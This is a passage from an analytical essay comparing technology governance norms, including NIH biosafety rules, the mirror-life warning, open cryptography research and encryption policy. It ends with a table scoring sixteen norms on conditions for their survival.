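The NIH did not need a new law to enforce its guidelines, because it could withhold grants. A university that takes NIH money for recombinant DNA research has to apply the rules even to experiments that someone else pays for, so one careless laboratory can put other laboratories' grants there at risk. That gives colleagues and administrators a reason to watch each other. As with broadcasting licences, those who follow the rules get something valuable in return, in this case funding.

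The NIH guidelines did not bind companies that took no NIH money. Genentech, which Boyer co-founded in 1976, was the first of many firms set up to sell products made with recombinant DNA. Grace reports that companies followed the guidelines anyway, and she lists legal liability and the prospect of legislation among the factors that seem to have influenced events. Members of Congress introduced bills to regulate the research in the late 1970s, but none passed. Since the firms had reason to fear that misbehaviour would lead to regulation, their compliance is only weak evidence that a restraint can last without an enforcer.

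### What Cambridge added

Cambridge, Massachusetts, went further than Congress. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory there for some of the riskier permitted experiments. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings that summer, and scientists argued on both sides. The city council imposed a temporary ban and set up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

The board heard evidence for several months, then recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance along those lines, which applied to everyone in the city, including companies.

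The result is good evidence that outsiders strengthened the settlement. The board's members had no experiments to protect and could have recommended a ban, but they examined the scientists' rules and accepted most of them. Their approval gave the rules a legitimacy that a meeting of biologists could not. The ordinance also bound private firms, which the rules had not. Firms still came, and the city later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

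Aidinoff and Kaiser's argument that experts' agreements are rarely enough on their own fits Cambridge better than it fits the rest of the country. Only a few other places passed similar laws, yet laboratories elsewhere also followed the guidelines. The NIH's money was probably enough to make most of them comply, and Cambridge mattered mainly as a warning of what might happen if scientists lost the public's trust.

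### The overhaul of 2025 and 2026

The RAC outlived most of the limits it was set up to oversee. Its focus moved from bacteria to gene therapy, in which doctors put new genetic material into patients. In 2019 the NIH ended the committee's review of individual gene-therapy trials, reasoning that local committees and the Food and Drug Administration already oversaw them. NExTRAC, a new advisory committee with a broader remit, replaced the RAC that year.

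NExTRAC's members learned by email in May 2025 that the NIH was closing the committee, according to a news report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. The NIH formally re-established it that September in a notice titled *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025).

That same month the NIH (2025) announced a general overhaul of its biosafety rules. It published a draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) on 19 August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The draft would replace the guidelines that date back to 1976. The NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026) scheduled the final version for autumn 2026, and the new rules would take effect six months after publication.

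The guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The draft would cover all biomedical laboratory research with potential biohazards, including unaltered disease agents and toxins, so recombinant DNA, the reason for the system, would be only one of its subjects. Genetically modified plants would no longer be covered.

The procedures would survive this change of subject. Each institution would still need a committee of at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution. Containment would still depend on risk, and the NIH would still enforce the rules through grants. Local committees would gain discretion, according to a comparison of the old and new rules by the NIH (2026). They now need the agency's approval to lower the containment level of any project. Under the draft, they would need it only for the more dangerous agents, and only the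 first time. They could also let one member approve some low-risk work. In exchange, institutions would have to post all their incident reports online, including those too minor to send to the NIH.

The federal government has returned to prohibiting the most dangerous research. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes a new government-wide policy that bans "dangerous gain-of-function research", broadly meaning work that could make a disease agent more harmful or contagious. The NIH has paused projects that may fall into this class until it has written detailed rules. This pause came from an executive order, unlike the 1974 pause, which biologists called themselves.

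### Was Asilomar a good model?

J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, objects less to the 1975 rules than to the lesson people have drawn from them. He argues that scientists and officials learned from Asilomar that experts should decide what is at stake in a new technology, and that law and public debate can only catch up afterwards. The organisers made such a decision when they left weapons and the alteration of human beings off the agenda, which turned a broad public question into a technical one that molecular biologists could answer.

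Grace reports that Berg defended the process by arguing that scientists gained public confidence when they drew attention to the dangers of their own research, stopped it and then accepted strict rules. He thought the public would have trusted them much less if somebody else had raised the alarm.

Both can be right, because Berg was describing how the public reacted to the scientists' openness, and Hurlbut is asking who chose the question. Cambridge helps Hurlbut's case on that point, since a board made up mostly of laypeople mastered the subject in a few months and reached a sensible result. But the Asilomar participants probably also needed a narrow agenda to finish in four days. If they had tried to settle human genetic engineering as well, they might have left with no safety rules.

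Grace asked whether early efforts to reduce a technological risk can work, and reached a mixed verdict. The Asilomar scientists met their immediate goals, but they didn't avert a disaster, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether the Asilomar group should have known that at the time.

She then asks whether the precautions would have helped had the dangers been real. Suppose a dangerous organism escapes about once a month, and better procedures halve the chance. The procedures remove half the harm if the organism causes a brief stomach ache, but if the first escape would destroy civilisation, they only delay that by about a month. Containment rules like Asilomar's therefore suit hazards that people can survive and learn from. To prevent a disaster that a single escape could cause, the scientists would have had to stop the research for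 good. Grace doubts that they would have done so on suspicion alone, because many of them felt strongly that nobody should constrain science.

### The Bermuda rules on genome data

In February 1996 the leaders of the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all human DNA, met in Bermuda. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St Louis had already shared data freely while sequencing a worm's DNA. They persuaded the other attendees that laboratories should put new human DNA sequences into public databases, preferably within 24 hours.

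A laboratory that released its data overnight gave up a real advantage, because rivals could publish first and the genes became harder for anyone to patent. But a few funders paid for nearly all the work, chiefly the Wellcome Trust in Britain and the NIH and the Department of Energy in the United States. They made rapid release a condition of their grants, so the laboratories gave up this advantage together.

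The rule again did not bind private firms. Celera, a company founded in 1998 to sequence the genome faster, could use the public project's data and sell access to its own. This competition gave the public laboratories another reason to release everything quickly, because anything they published became harder for a company to own.

The 24-hour deadline did not spread to genetics in general. It suited a handful of large centres reading one shared genome much better than thousands of smaller laboratories, particularly once those laboratories were studying patients whose privacy they had to protect. A 2014 NIH policy let researchers withhold human data for about six months. Scientists are still expected to share genome data, often before publication. Journals were already asking authors to deposit sequences when they published, so some sharing would have become normal without the Bermuda meeting.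 Sulston and Waterston's particular contribution was rapid release, which has mostly been abandoned.

### The call not to build mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA with right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse all these molecules. None exists, and scientists can't yet make all the parts.

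In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might cause infections that people, animals and plants couldn't fight. The viruses and amoebae that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. Two of the scientists explain in an article for Think Global Health that built-in safeguards would not solve the problem. A designer could make the bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but someone with moderate training could later remove that dependence.

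Some of the 38 had spent years working towards mirror life, so for them the call meant giving up a research goal. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million for a project to build mirror cells, according to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026). Chinese and European funders had also backed related work. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group was known to be pursuing a mirror organism in July 2026.

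The warning about mirror life came much earlier in the technology's development than the 1974 warning about recombinant DNA. Berg's committee was worried about experiments that laboratories could already do, and Grace found little sign that anyone at Asilomar was preparing for dangers 15 years off. Estimates put mirror life 10 to 30 years away. That leaves more time to write rules, but it also makes present compliance less impressive, since nobody is giving up a result they could have next year.

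Not everyone accepts the danger. In Scientific American's *Creating 'Mirror Life' Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington said that mirror bacteria would be "at a gross competitive disadvantage" and wouldn't survive well. The immune system might also recognise a mirror microbe, because the sugar chains it uses to tell the body's own cells from invaders already vary in handedness between species. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy group, wants laboratories to check this with experiments that would not bring mirror life any closer.

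The call gained more support at the anniversary of the 1975 meeting. About 300 people gathered at Asilomar in February 2025, according to one participant's MIT Media Lab account, and this time they discussed biological weapons as well as AI and synthetic cells. Participants drafted short statements called entreaties rather than a single set of rules. Each entreaty needed at least 30 participants as named authors or endorsers, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 passed. Nearly 100 people signed the one on mirror life, which opposes creating it "unless future research convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks".

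Funders don't have to act on a request. In 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations it received into a single set of grant conditions, but the response to the mirror-life warning has been piecemeal. Several American funders have said they won't fund attempts to create mirror life. The main British public funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but in February 2026 Fady was disappointed that no major scientific body had adopted one.

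Scientists also disagree about how far research should go toward a living mirror cell. Mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down more slowly. The hard case is a mirror ribosome, a mirror version of the machine that cells use to build proteins. It would make such drugs easier to produce, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to mirror life. Fady would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if scientists never put it into a cell. In 1975 biologists could settle disputes like this by assigning an experiment to a higher level of containment and lowering the level later. That works poorly if a single escape might be irreversible.

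In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to make mirror life was growing and called for governments to agree on "red lines", according to United Nations University. In November the policy institute RAND was still explaining the basics to officials. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) aims to give them a shared set of facts before they discuss what to do. Carnegie Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group* is drafting recommendations for governments and scientific institutions. One of its four chairs, Maria Leptin, serves in a personal capacity but is president of the European Research Council, a large public funder that could attach conditions to its grants as the NIH did.

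## Cryptography: open research and strong encryption against state opposition

Unlike the biologists at Asilomar, who had their main funder's support, the cryptographers who began publishing in the 1970s faced opposition from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones. Even so, two norms took hold outside government. Researchers publish their methods and try to break one another's, and people and companies may encrypt their data so that governments can't read it. Open research is now much less at risk than the freedom to use strong encryption.

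### Kerckhoffs's principle

Encryption turns a message into text that only someone with the right key can read. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born language teacher in Paris, listed the requirements for a good military cipher. One was that the system should not need to be secret and could fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Cryptographers now usually say that security should rest on the key alone. An army can change a captured key overnight, but it may take years to replace every cipher machine.

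Kerckhoffs's principle doesn't oblige anyone to publish. A government can design a cipher that stays secure even if the enemy captures it, and still keep it secret to make the enemy's work harder. The argument for publishing is that outsiders find mistakes the designers missed. Suppose each competent reviewer, working independently, has a 5 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw. Five reviewers inside an agency would all miss it 77 per cent of the time, but 100 outsiders would all miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. The NSA could reply that its five reviewers were far better than the outsiders, and in the 1970s that was probably true.

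### How strangers can agree on a secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to encrypt messages had to share a secret key first, perhaps by courier. This was difficult for armies and unworkable for a shop with a million customers it had never met. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, then at Stanford University, proposed a way round the problem in *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976).

Suppose Ann and Ben publicly agree to use the prime number 23 and the base 5. Ann secretly picks 6. She works out 5⁶, which is 15,625, divides it by 23 and sends Ben the remainder, 8. Ben secretly picks 15, divides 5¹⁵ by 23 and sends Ann the remainder, 19. Ann then raises 19 to the power of 6, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 2. Ben raises 8 to the power of 15, divides by 23 and also gets 2. Both have found the remainder of 5 to the power of 6 × 15, so they share a number that neither sent.

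An eavesdropper knows 23, 5, 8 and 19, but needs one of the secret powers to find the key. With a prime this small, she can try every possibility in a few minutes. Real systems can use primes of more than 600 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to find the secret power for primes that large with an ordinary computer.

Diffie and Hellman also described public-key cryptography more generally. Each person has two mathematically related keys, one public and one private. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message that only the private key can decrypt. The owner can also use the private key to sign a message, and anyone can check the signature with the public key. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found RSA, a practical system that did both.

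### Two discoveries and one norm

Mathematicians at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had already found most of this. James Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone believed secure communication was impossible without a shared secret, so nobody looked for a way to do it. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone, whose unknown author proposed that the person receiving a call should add noise to the line and then subtract it, which only that person could do. Ellis realised that the recipient could also take part in encryption, and in 1970 he proved that such a system was possible in theory.

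Ellis's number theory was too weak for him to build a nonsecret encryption system. Clifford Cocks did so in 1973, with what was essentially RSA. Malcolm Williamson later devised the same key exchange as Diffie and Hellman. According to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998), GCHQ told the public about this work only in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died. *Going to war over prime numbers*, in Times Higher Education, reports that Diffie accepted the British claim to parallel invention.

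The mathematics would therefore have appeared without Diffie and Hellman. It would probably also have become public soon, because Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, independently worked out a weaker way for strangers to agree on a key in 1974. But the British discovery created no norm of open research and no civilian products. Ellis explains that most scientists want to be the first to publish, while cryptographers get the most value from their work by hiding it from adversaries.

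Whether Ellis, Diffie and Hellman published depended more on their workplaces than on their personalities. Ellis could not have published without breaking the law, whereas universities reward professors for publishing. Diffie and Hellman's personal contribution is easier to see after 1976, when publishing became risky.

In July 1977 an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the engineering society that published Hellman's papers, warning that it might be breaking the law on arms exports. Meyer gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) reports that Stanford's lawyer thought publication was legal and promised to defend Hellman, but added that "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you". That October, Hellman presented two students' papers at a conference while the students stood beside him. The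 government did nothing. By then it had little left to protect, because MIT had offered a report on RSA to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one.

### Admiral Inman's voluntary review

The government tried to silence other inventors. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes how George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office ordered him not to disclose how it worked, under threat of two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order about a cheap voice scrambler. Both orders caused an uproar, and the government lifted them within months.

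Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, sought a law to restrict cryptographic research, but an internal NSA history records that the bill was "dead on arrival". He sought voluntary cooperation instead. In 1981 a group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university officials and the NSA's lawyer recommended that authors send papers to the agency and to a journal at the same time. The NSA could propose cuts or delays, and an author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director. Nobody had to take part or accept the result. Davida dissented, partly because he feared a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

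In *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency*, Landau compared the arrangement to the controls that physicists had faced since Los Alamos and biologists since 1976. She wrote that mathematicians had been free of restraint until then.

The review had a good chance of working because only a few dozen people did this research, most of them knew each other, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Taking part was also little burden to them. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had seen about 46 papers by 1982, found security problems in two, and resolved them with the authors. The agency worried that a single "blockbuster" paper might slip through.

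The system lasted about a decade. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it "fell apart" because uses for cryptography multiplied. This brought in more researchers, many of them working for companies, and the NSA had no way to reward those who cooperated or punish those who didn't. In 1989, Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish Merkle's paper on new ciphers he had designed there, but one leaked copy was enough to defeat the agency. Someone gave it to John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner, who posted it on Usenet.

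The NSA had also tried to gain influence through grants, a method that had worked well for the NIH. From 1977 the NSA reviewed cryptography proposals sent to the National Science Foundation, but the Foundation reserved the right to fund them anyway. When the NSA offered to fund Adleman's research itself, he protested and eventually got a Foundation grant. The agency had already missed its best opportunity when it approved the grant that Rivest used to develop RSA. According to the NSA's internal history, nobody noticed the threat because Rivest had described his plans too vaguely.

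### From a 56-bit key to an open competition

The NSA had more success with standards. In the 1970s the National Bureau of Standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopted an IBM cipher as the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which banks and other businesses came to use widely. The NSA wanted IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise left 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion, 256 times fewer than in IBM's design.

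Diffie and Hellman objected that a government could try every key. In 1977 they described a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that could do this in about 20 hours. They estimated it would cost $20 million. They campaigned hard for a longer key but didn't get one. In 1979 Inman called the charge that the NSA had tampered with the standard "totally false", but the declassified history contradicts his denial.

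Around 1990 academics discovered a powerful new attack and found that DES resisted it unusually well, which showed that the NSA had not simply sabotaged the cipher. IBM's designers had known about the attack and kept quiet at the NSA's request. DES also helped open research, though the NSA probably didn't intend it to, because the Bureau published the whole design and gave academics a serious cipher to practise attacking.

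In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in 56 hours. By then NIST was already looking for a replacement, and this time it ran a public competition. Fifteen teams from around the world submitted designs, which they and other cryptographers spent a little over two years trying to break. In October 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. It became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with a key of at least 128 bits. In 2003 the NSA approved AES for American government secrets.

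Diffie and Hellman's campaign may have had its main effect 20 years later. A standards body that wanted foreign companies to trust its next cipher had good reason to avoid another argument about what the NSA had done to the design. This fits the organisational view well, because open review became the normal way to choose a standard after NIST adopted it as a procedure.

### PGP, the Clipper chip and the export rules

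In 1991 a Senate bill included a clause calling on communications companies to ensure the government could read their customers' messages. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, responded by finishing Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that let people encrypt email with public keys. He gave it away, and copies soon spread abroad. American law treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it, so federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Meanwhile MIT's press printed PGP's source code as a book. The export rules didn't cover books, and readers abroad could scan the pages.

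The government's alternative was the Clipper chip, announced in 1993. It would encrypt telephone calls with an 80-bit key, using a cipher the NSA kept secret. Each chip also sent the call's key in a locked block of data, which officials could open by combining two numbers held by separate agencies. The receiving chip would not work unless the block passed a check.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the Clipper chip's check was only 16 bits long, so a random block would pass about once in every 65,536 tries. His equipment could make that many attempts in about 40 minutes, which meant a user could get the encryption while leaving officials with a useless key. The NSA pointed out that waiting 40 minutes to start a phone call is impractical. But companies and civil liberties groups already disliked the chip, and Blaze's discovery made it look poorly designed as well as intrusive.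 Hardly anyone outside government bought Clipper telephones, and the plan had failed within a few years. The episode also supported the case for open review, since Blaze had found in a few months of outside testing what the chip's designers had missed.

Daniel Bernstein, a Berkeley graduate student, challenged the export rules in court after the State Department told him he needed an arms licence to publish an encryption program. A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code was speech protected by the Constitution, and two of three appeal judges agreed in 1999. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case, but before it did, the government changed the rules in January 2000, letting companies export strong encryption after a single review and lifting most restrictions on source code that anyone could download. Bernstein's case ended without a final ruling.

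### What commerce would have done anyway

Demand probably explains most of the timing. A 1981 report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, predicted that strong cryptography would soon cost almost nothing to build into equipment and that civilian needs would increasingly conflict with national security. But for years few people wanted it. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that "you had a supply but no demand" and that the harm to intelligence was smaller than he had feared.

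That changed when people began to shop on the web in the mid-1990s. Netscape built encryption into its browser but had to offer foreign customers a version with 40-bit keys. Even DES had 65,536 times as many possible keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using other people's idle computers. American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign rivals without such limits. Congress or the White House would very likely have loosened the rules by the early 2000s even without Zimmermann, Blaze or Bernstein. Bernstein's greatest effect was perhaps on how the rules treated free source code, which the companies had less reason to lobby for.

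Many web servers still accepted keys weakened to comply with the rules long after 2000, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

Commerce explains less about the adoption of end-to-end encryption, in which only the sender and recipient hold the keys. An online shop needs to stop criminals from reading a card number in transit, but the shop can read the number itself. When WhatsApp finished encrypting its users' messages end to end in 2016, it gave up the ability to read them and came into new conflicts with governments. It used a protocol that Trevor Perrin and Moxie Marlinspike had developed in a small group whose purpose was privacy. WhatsApp's co-founder Jan Koum said his childhood in the Soviet Union was part of his reason. PGP was too awkward for most people to use, but more than a billion people got the kind of privacy Zimmermann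 had wanted for them through WhatsApp, whose co-founder happened to share his aim.

### Pressure on encrypted services

Although governments can't withdraw a published theorem, they can give orders to the few companies that run most people's messaging and storage. The most important recent case involves Apple's Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud files only on the customer's devices, so Apple can't read the files even under a court order. In early 2025 the press reported that the British government had secretly told Apple to keep the ability to read them. That February, Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain.

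The judgment of the tribunal that heard Apple's challenge describes what happened next (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The Financial Times reported a new order that September. Apple's first claim ended because circumstances had changed, and the company brought a second in July 2026.

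On 19 November 2026 a UK tribunal confirmed that the government had given Apple an encryption notice, something officials had refused to admit for almost two years. The judges remarked that "anyone with even a passing interest" already knew, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules*. They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and a hearing on that is due in the first half of 2027. A government spokesperson quoted by Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, compared the power to a judge's authority to let police search a home or open a parcel. However, Apple can decrypt users' data only if it keeps a key, which a thief or another government might obtain.

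The European Union has moved the other way, for now. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law against child sexual abuse that would have covered end-to-end encrypted messages, using software to check them on the user's device, outside the encryption. Rudl (2026) reports in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* that the European Parliament rejected this, and that the member states did too after years of negotiation. A temporary law adopted in July 2026 lets companies scan messages voluntarily until April 2028 but exempts end-to-end encrypted messages.

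The exemption in the permanent law is still provisional. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) reports that negotiators were due to meet on 8 December 2026 and were mainly arguing about unencrypted services. At least nine governments wanted to let companies search for known abuse images, new ones, and adults grooming children. Parliament wanted to limit searches to particular suspects and known images. Patrick Breyer, a former member of the Parliament who campaigns against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026) that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning.

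Strong encryption has never been a worldwide norm. Chinese law requires telecom and internet companies to help the authorities decrypt messages, and Indian rules can oblige large messaging services to identify the original sender of a message. Where the norm holds, it is much more vulnerable than the norm of open research, because a government can cut millions of people off from an encrypted service by sending a single notice to one company.

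### HAWK and open review

Open review has also had failures. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. Cryptographic programs use random numbers to make keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can find the keys. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the generator's design might be able to predict its output. Despite this warning, NIST kept the generator until documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had planted the weakness.

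NIST's current work on quantum-resistant standards has gone better. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and the Diffie–Hellman exchange, so since 2016 NIST has been running public contests for replacements, publishing the candidates and asking people to attack them. Liu (2025) was still encouraging this on NIST's behalf in December 2025, in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*. In an earlier contest, researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a laptop.

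Nine signature schemes reached the third round of NIST's selection process on 14 May 2026, according to the agency's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026). One was HAWK, whose designers included researchers in Leiden and Amsterdam. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview then found a much faster attack on HAWK. Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, and the work cost roughly $100,000. The person supervising them was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly helped keep them organised.

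HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to tell whether two lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, have the same shape. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice would help an attacker, but didn't know whether anyone could find one efficiently. One copy of the model rejected the idea too early, and another worked out how to exploit it. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, about 67 million times fewer. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as large to regain the intended security, and small size was much of HAWK's appeal.

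A researcher posted the attack on NIST's public mailing list on 28 July. According to Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, another cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the post. Anthropic had told them about the attack privately in June. Withdrawing HAWK was somewhat disappointing for its designers but didn't affect users, because nobody was using it. A separate paper, *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026), refuted another of the scheme's security claims, so human reviewers were still finding problems too.

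The same norm will be harder to follow if a model breaks a cipher that people depend on. In the same project, the model made the best attack on a weakened version of AES, with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack is still far from practical and doesn't threaten the full cipher, but Anthropic asks what researchers should do if an AI finds one that does. The company had shown its results to the US government and industry partners before publishing them, which is close to what Inman wanted from academics in 1981. Sharing a discovery early gives defenders time to prepare, but an intelligence agency could use it in the meantime, and replacing a cipher as widespread as AES would take years.

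## What separated the lasting norms from those that vanished

Cryptographers still publish their ciphers for others to attack, but their arrangement to show papers to the NSA before publication lasted only about a decade. The two norms began about five years apart in the same small field. The other technologies have similar pairs, so comparing all five may show why some norms lasted and others didn't.

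### Sixteen norms and six conditions

The table compares 16 norms on six conditions:

- Pays: leaving aside penalties, grants and legal privileges, each party gained by following the norm once others did.
- Spares income: the norm left open the main source of income for that kind of business.
- Early: people set it before a large installed base had grown up around something else.
- Usable: it was a rule precise enough to apply as written, or a working machine or program.
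- Backed: a body that could pay or punish the people it applied to kept it going.
- Visible: others could tell who was breaking it.

"Changed" means people still follow the norm but have given it a different use or meaning. The list leaves out the biologists' pause of 1974, which they always meant to be temporary, and the freedom to use strong encryption, which is more a permission than a rule.

| Norm | Outcome | Pays | Spares income | Early | Usable | Backed | Visible |
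|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-cycle supply in North America | Lasted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| General Electric's 40-cycle supply | Vanished | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Private power monopolies under state commissions | Lasted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ships and coastal stations answer every make of radio | Lasted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| American radio licences in the public interest | Changed | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
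| American ban on direct radio advertising | Vanished | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No advertising on the BBC | Lasted | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TCP/IP | Lasted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OSI for American federal networks | Vanished | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| No mass advertising on ARPANET and Usenet | Vanished | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| robots.txt | Changed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
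| Do Not Track | Vanished | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Graded containment and local biosafety committees | Lasted | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human DNA sequences released within 24 hours | Vanished | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ciphers published for others to attack | Lasted | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NSA review of cryptography papers | Vanished | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
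| Survivors among norms marked yes | | 5 of 7 | 8 of 12 | 9 of 13 | 8 of 12 | 7 of 9 | 9 of 15 |
| Survivors among norms marked no | | 4 of 9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 1 |

Nine of the 16 norms survived, two of them with a changed use or meaning. Whether a norm had a backer separates the survivors from the failures fairly well. Self-interest separates them less well than one might expect, because four norms that weren't in their followers' interest survived with a backer. We can learn almost nothing about visibility from this list, since only Do Not Track lacked it. Norms that people can break in secret are probably written about less, so few of them reach a list like this.

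A combination of conditions predicts survival better than any single condition. If we predict that a norm will survive when it came early and either benefited its followers or had a backer, we are right about 15 of the 16 norms.

The six conditions misclassify only the 24-hour rule for DNA sequences, which matches the biosafety committees and the power commissions on all six. Its funders later allowed longer delays as sequencing spread to thousands of smaller laboratories. So a backer sustains a norm only for as long as the backer wants to. The number and variety of people who must comply may be a seventh condition.

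Two of the examples that lasted each failed to meet one of the conditions. The BBC did without the income that most American stations relied on, and the public-interest standard was too vague to apply as written.

Studies of internet standards give some outside support. *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?* (Thaler and Aboba, 2008) compared protocols that succeeded with ones that failed. It concluded that the most important things for a new protocol are to meet a real need and to benefit early adopters before everyone else joins. Good technical design made little difference at first. WEP, an early way to encrypt Wi-Fi, spread despite serious faults because each network could turn it on independently and there was no alternative. Multicast, a way to send one stream to many receivers, failed between networks because every router on the path had to support it, while the main benefit went to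 the applications.

*Characterising the IETF Through the Lens of RFC Deployment* (McQuistin, Karan and colleagues, 2021) analysed 251 internet standards that an earlier team had labelled as widely deployed or not. Standards were more likely to succeed if they had no incumbent to compete with, which fits the importance of being early. *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015) found that compatibility with older equipment was key for extensions and new versions but not for entirely new protocols, as we'd expect if the installed base is the obstacle. But nearly all of these standards and protocols are coordination norms, so they provide little evidence about restraint.

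### Which conditions can replace others

*Qualitative comparative analysis* describes a method for comparing small numbers of cases that allows for several routes to the same outcome. The 16 norms seem to need such a method. Four of the five norms that had a backer but didn't benefit their followers survived, as did two of the three that benefited their followers but had no backer. None of the four norms with neither a backer nor a benefit to followers survived.

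Law or money can therefore sustain a norm when self-interest doesn't, usually by giving people something in return for following it. Power companies got a protected territory, broadcasters got a clear channel, biologists got their grants and the BBC got its licence fee, but the American advertising ban offered nothing in return.

A backer can sometimes make up for a standard's late arrival, but only if it controls most of the equipment or will pay to replace it. The Defense Department ordered its small network to switch to TCP/IP, and Southern California's power suppliers paid to convert their customers' clocks. OSI's backers had no such control. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that by the early 1990s many of the committees writing OSI standards were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. The OSI committees also tried to complete their specifications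 before anyone had built working versions, while the IETF required working code.

Officials can make up for a vague rule by deciding each case, but then the rule's meaning can change whenever new officials take over. In the 16 cases, the reputation of a norm's founders never made up for the absence of both self-interest and a backer. Reputation may have helped sustain the biologists' pause, but only briefly.

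### The four disputed points

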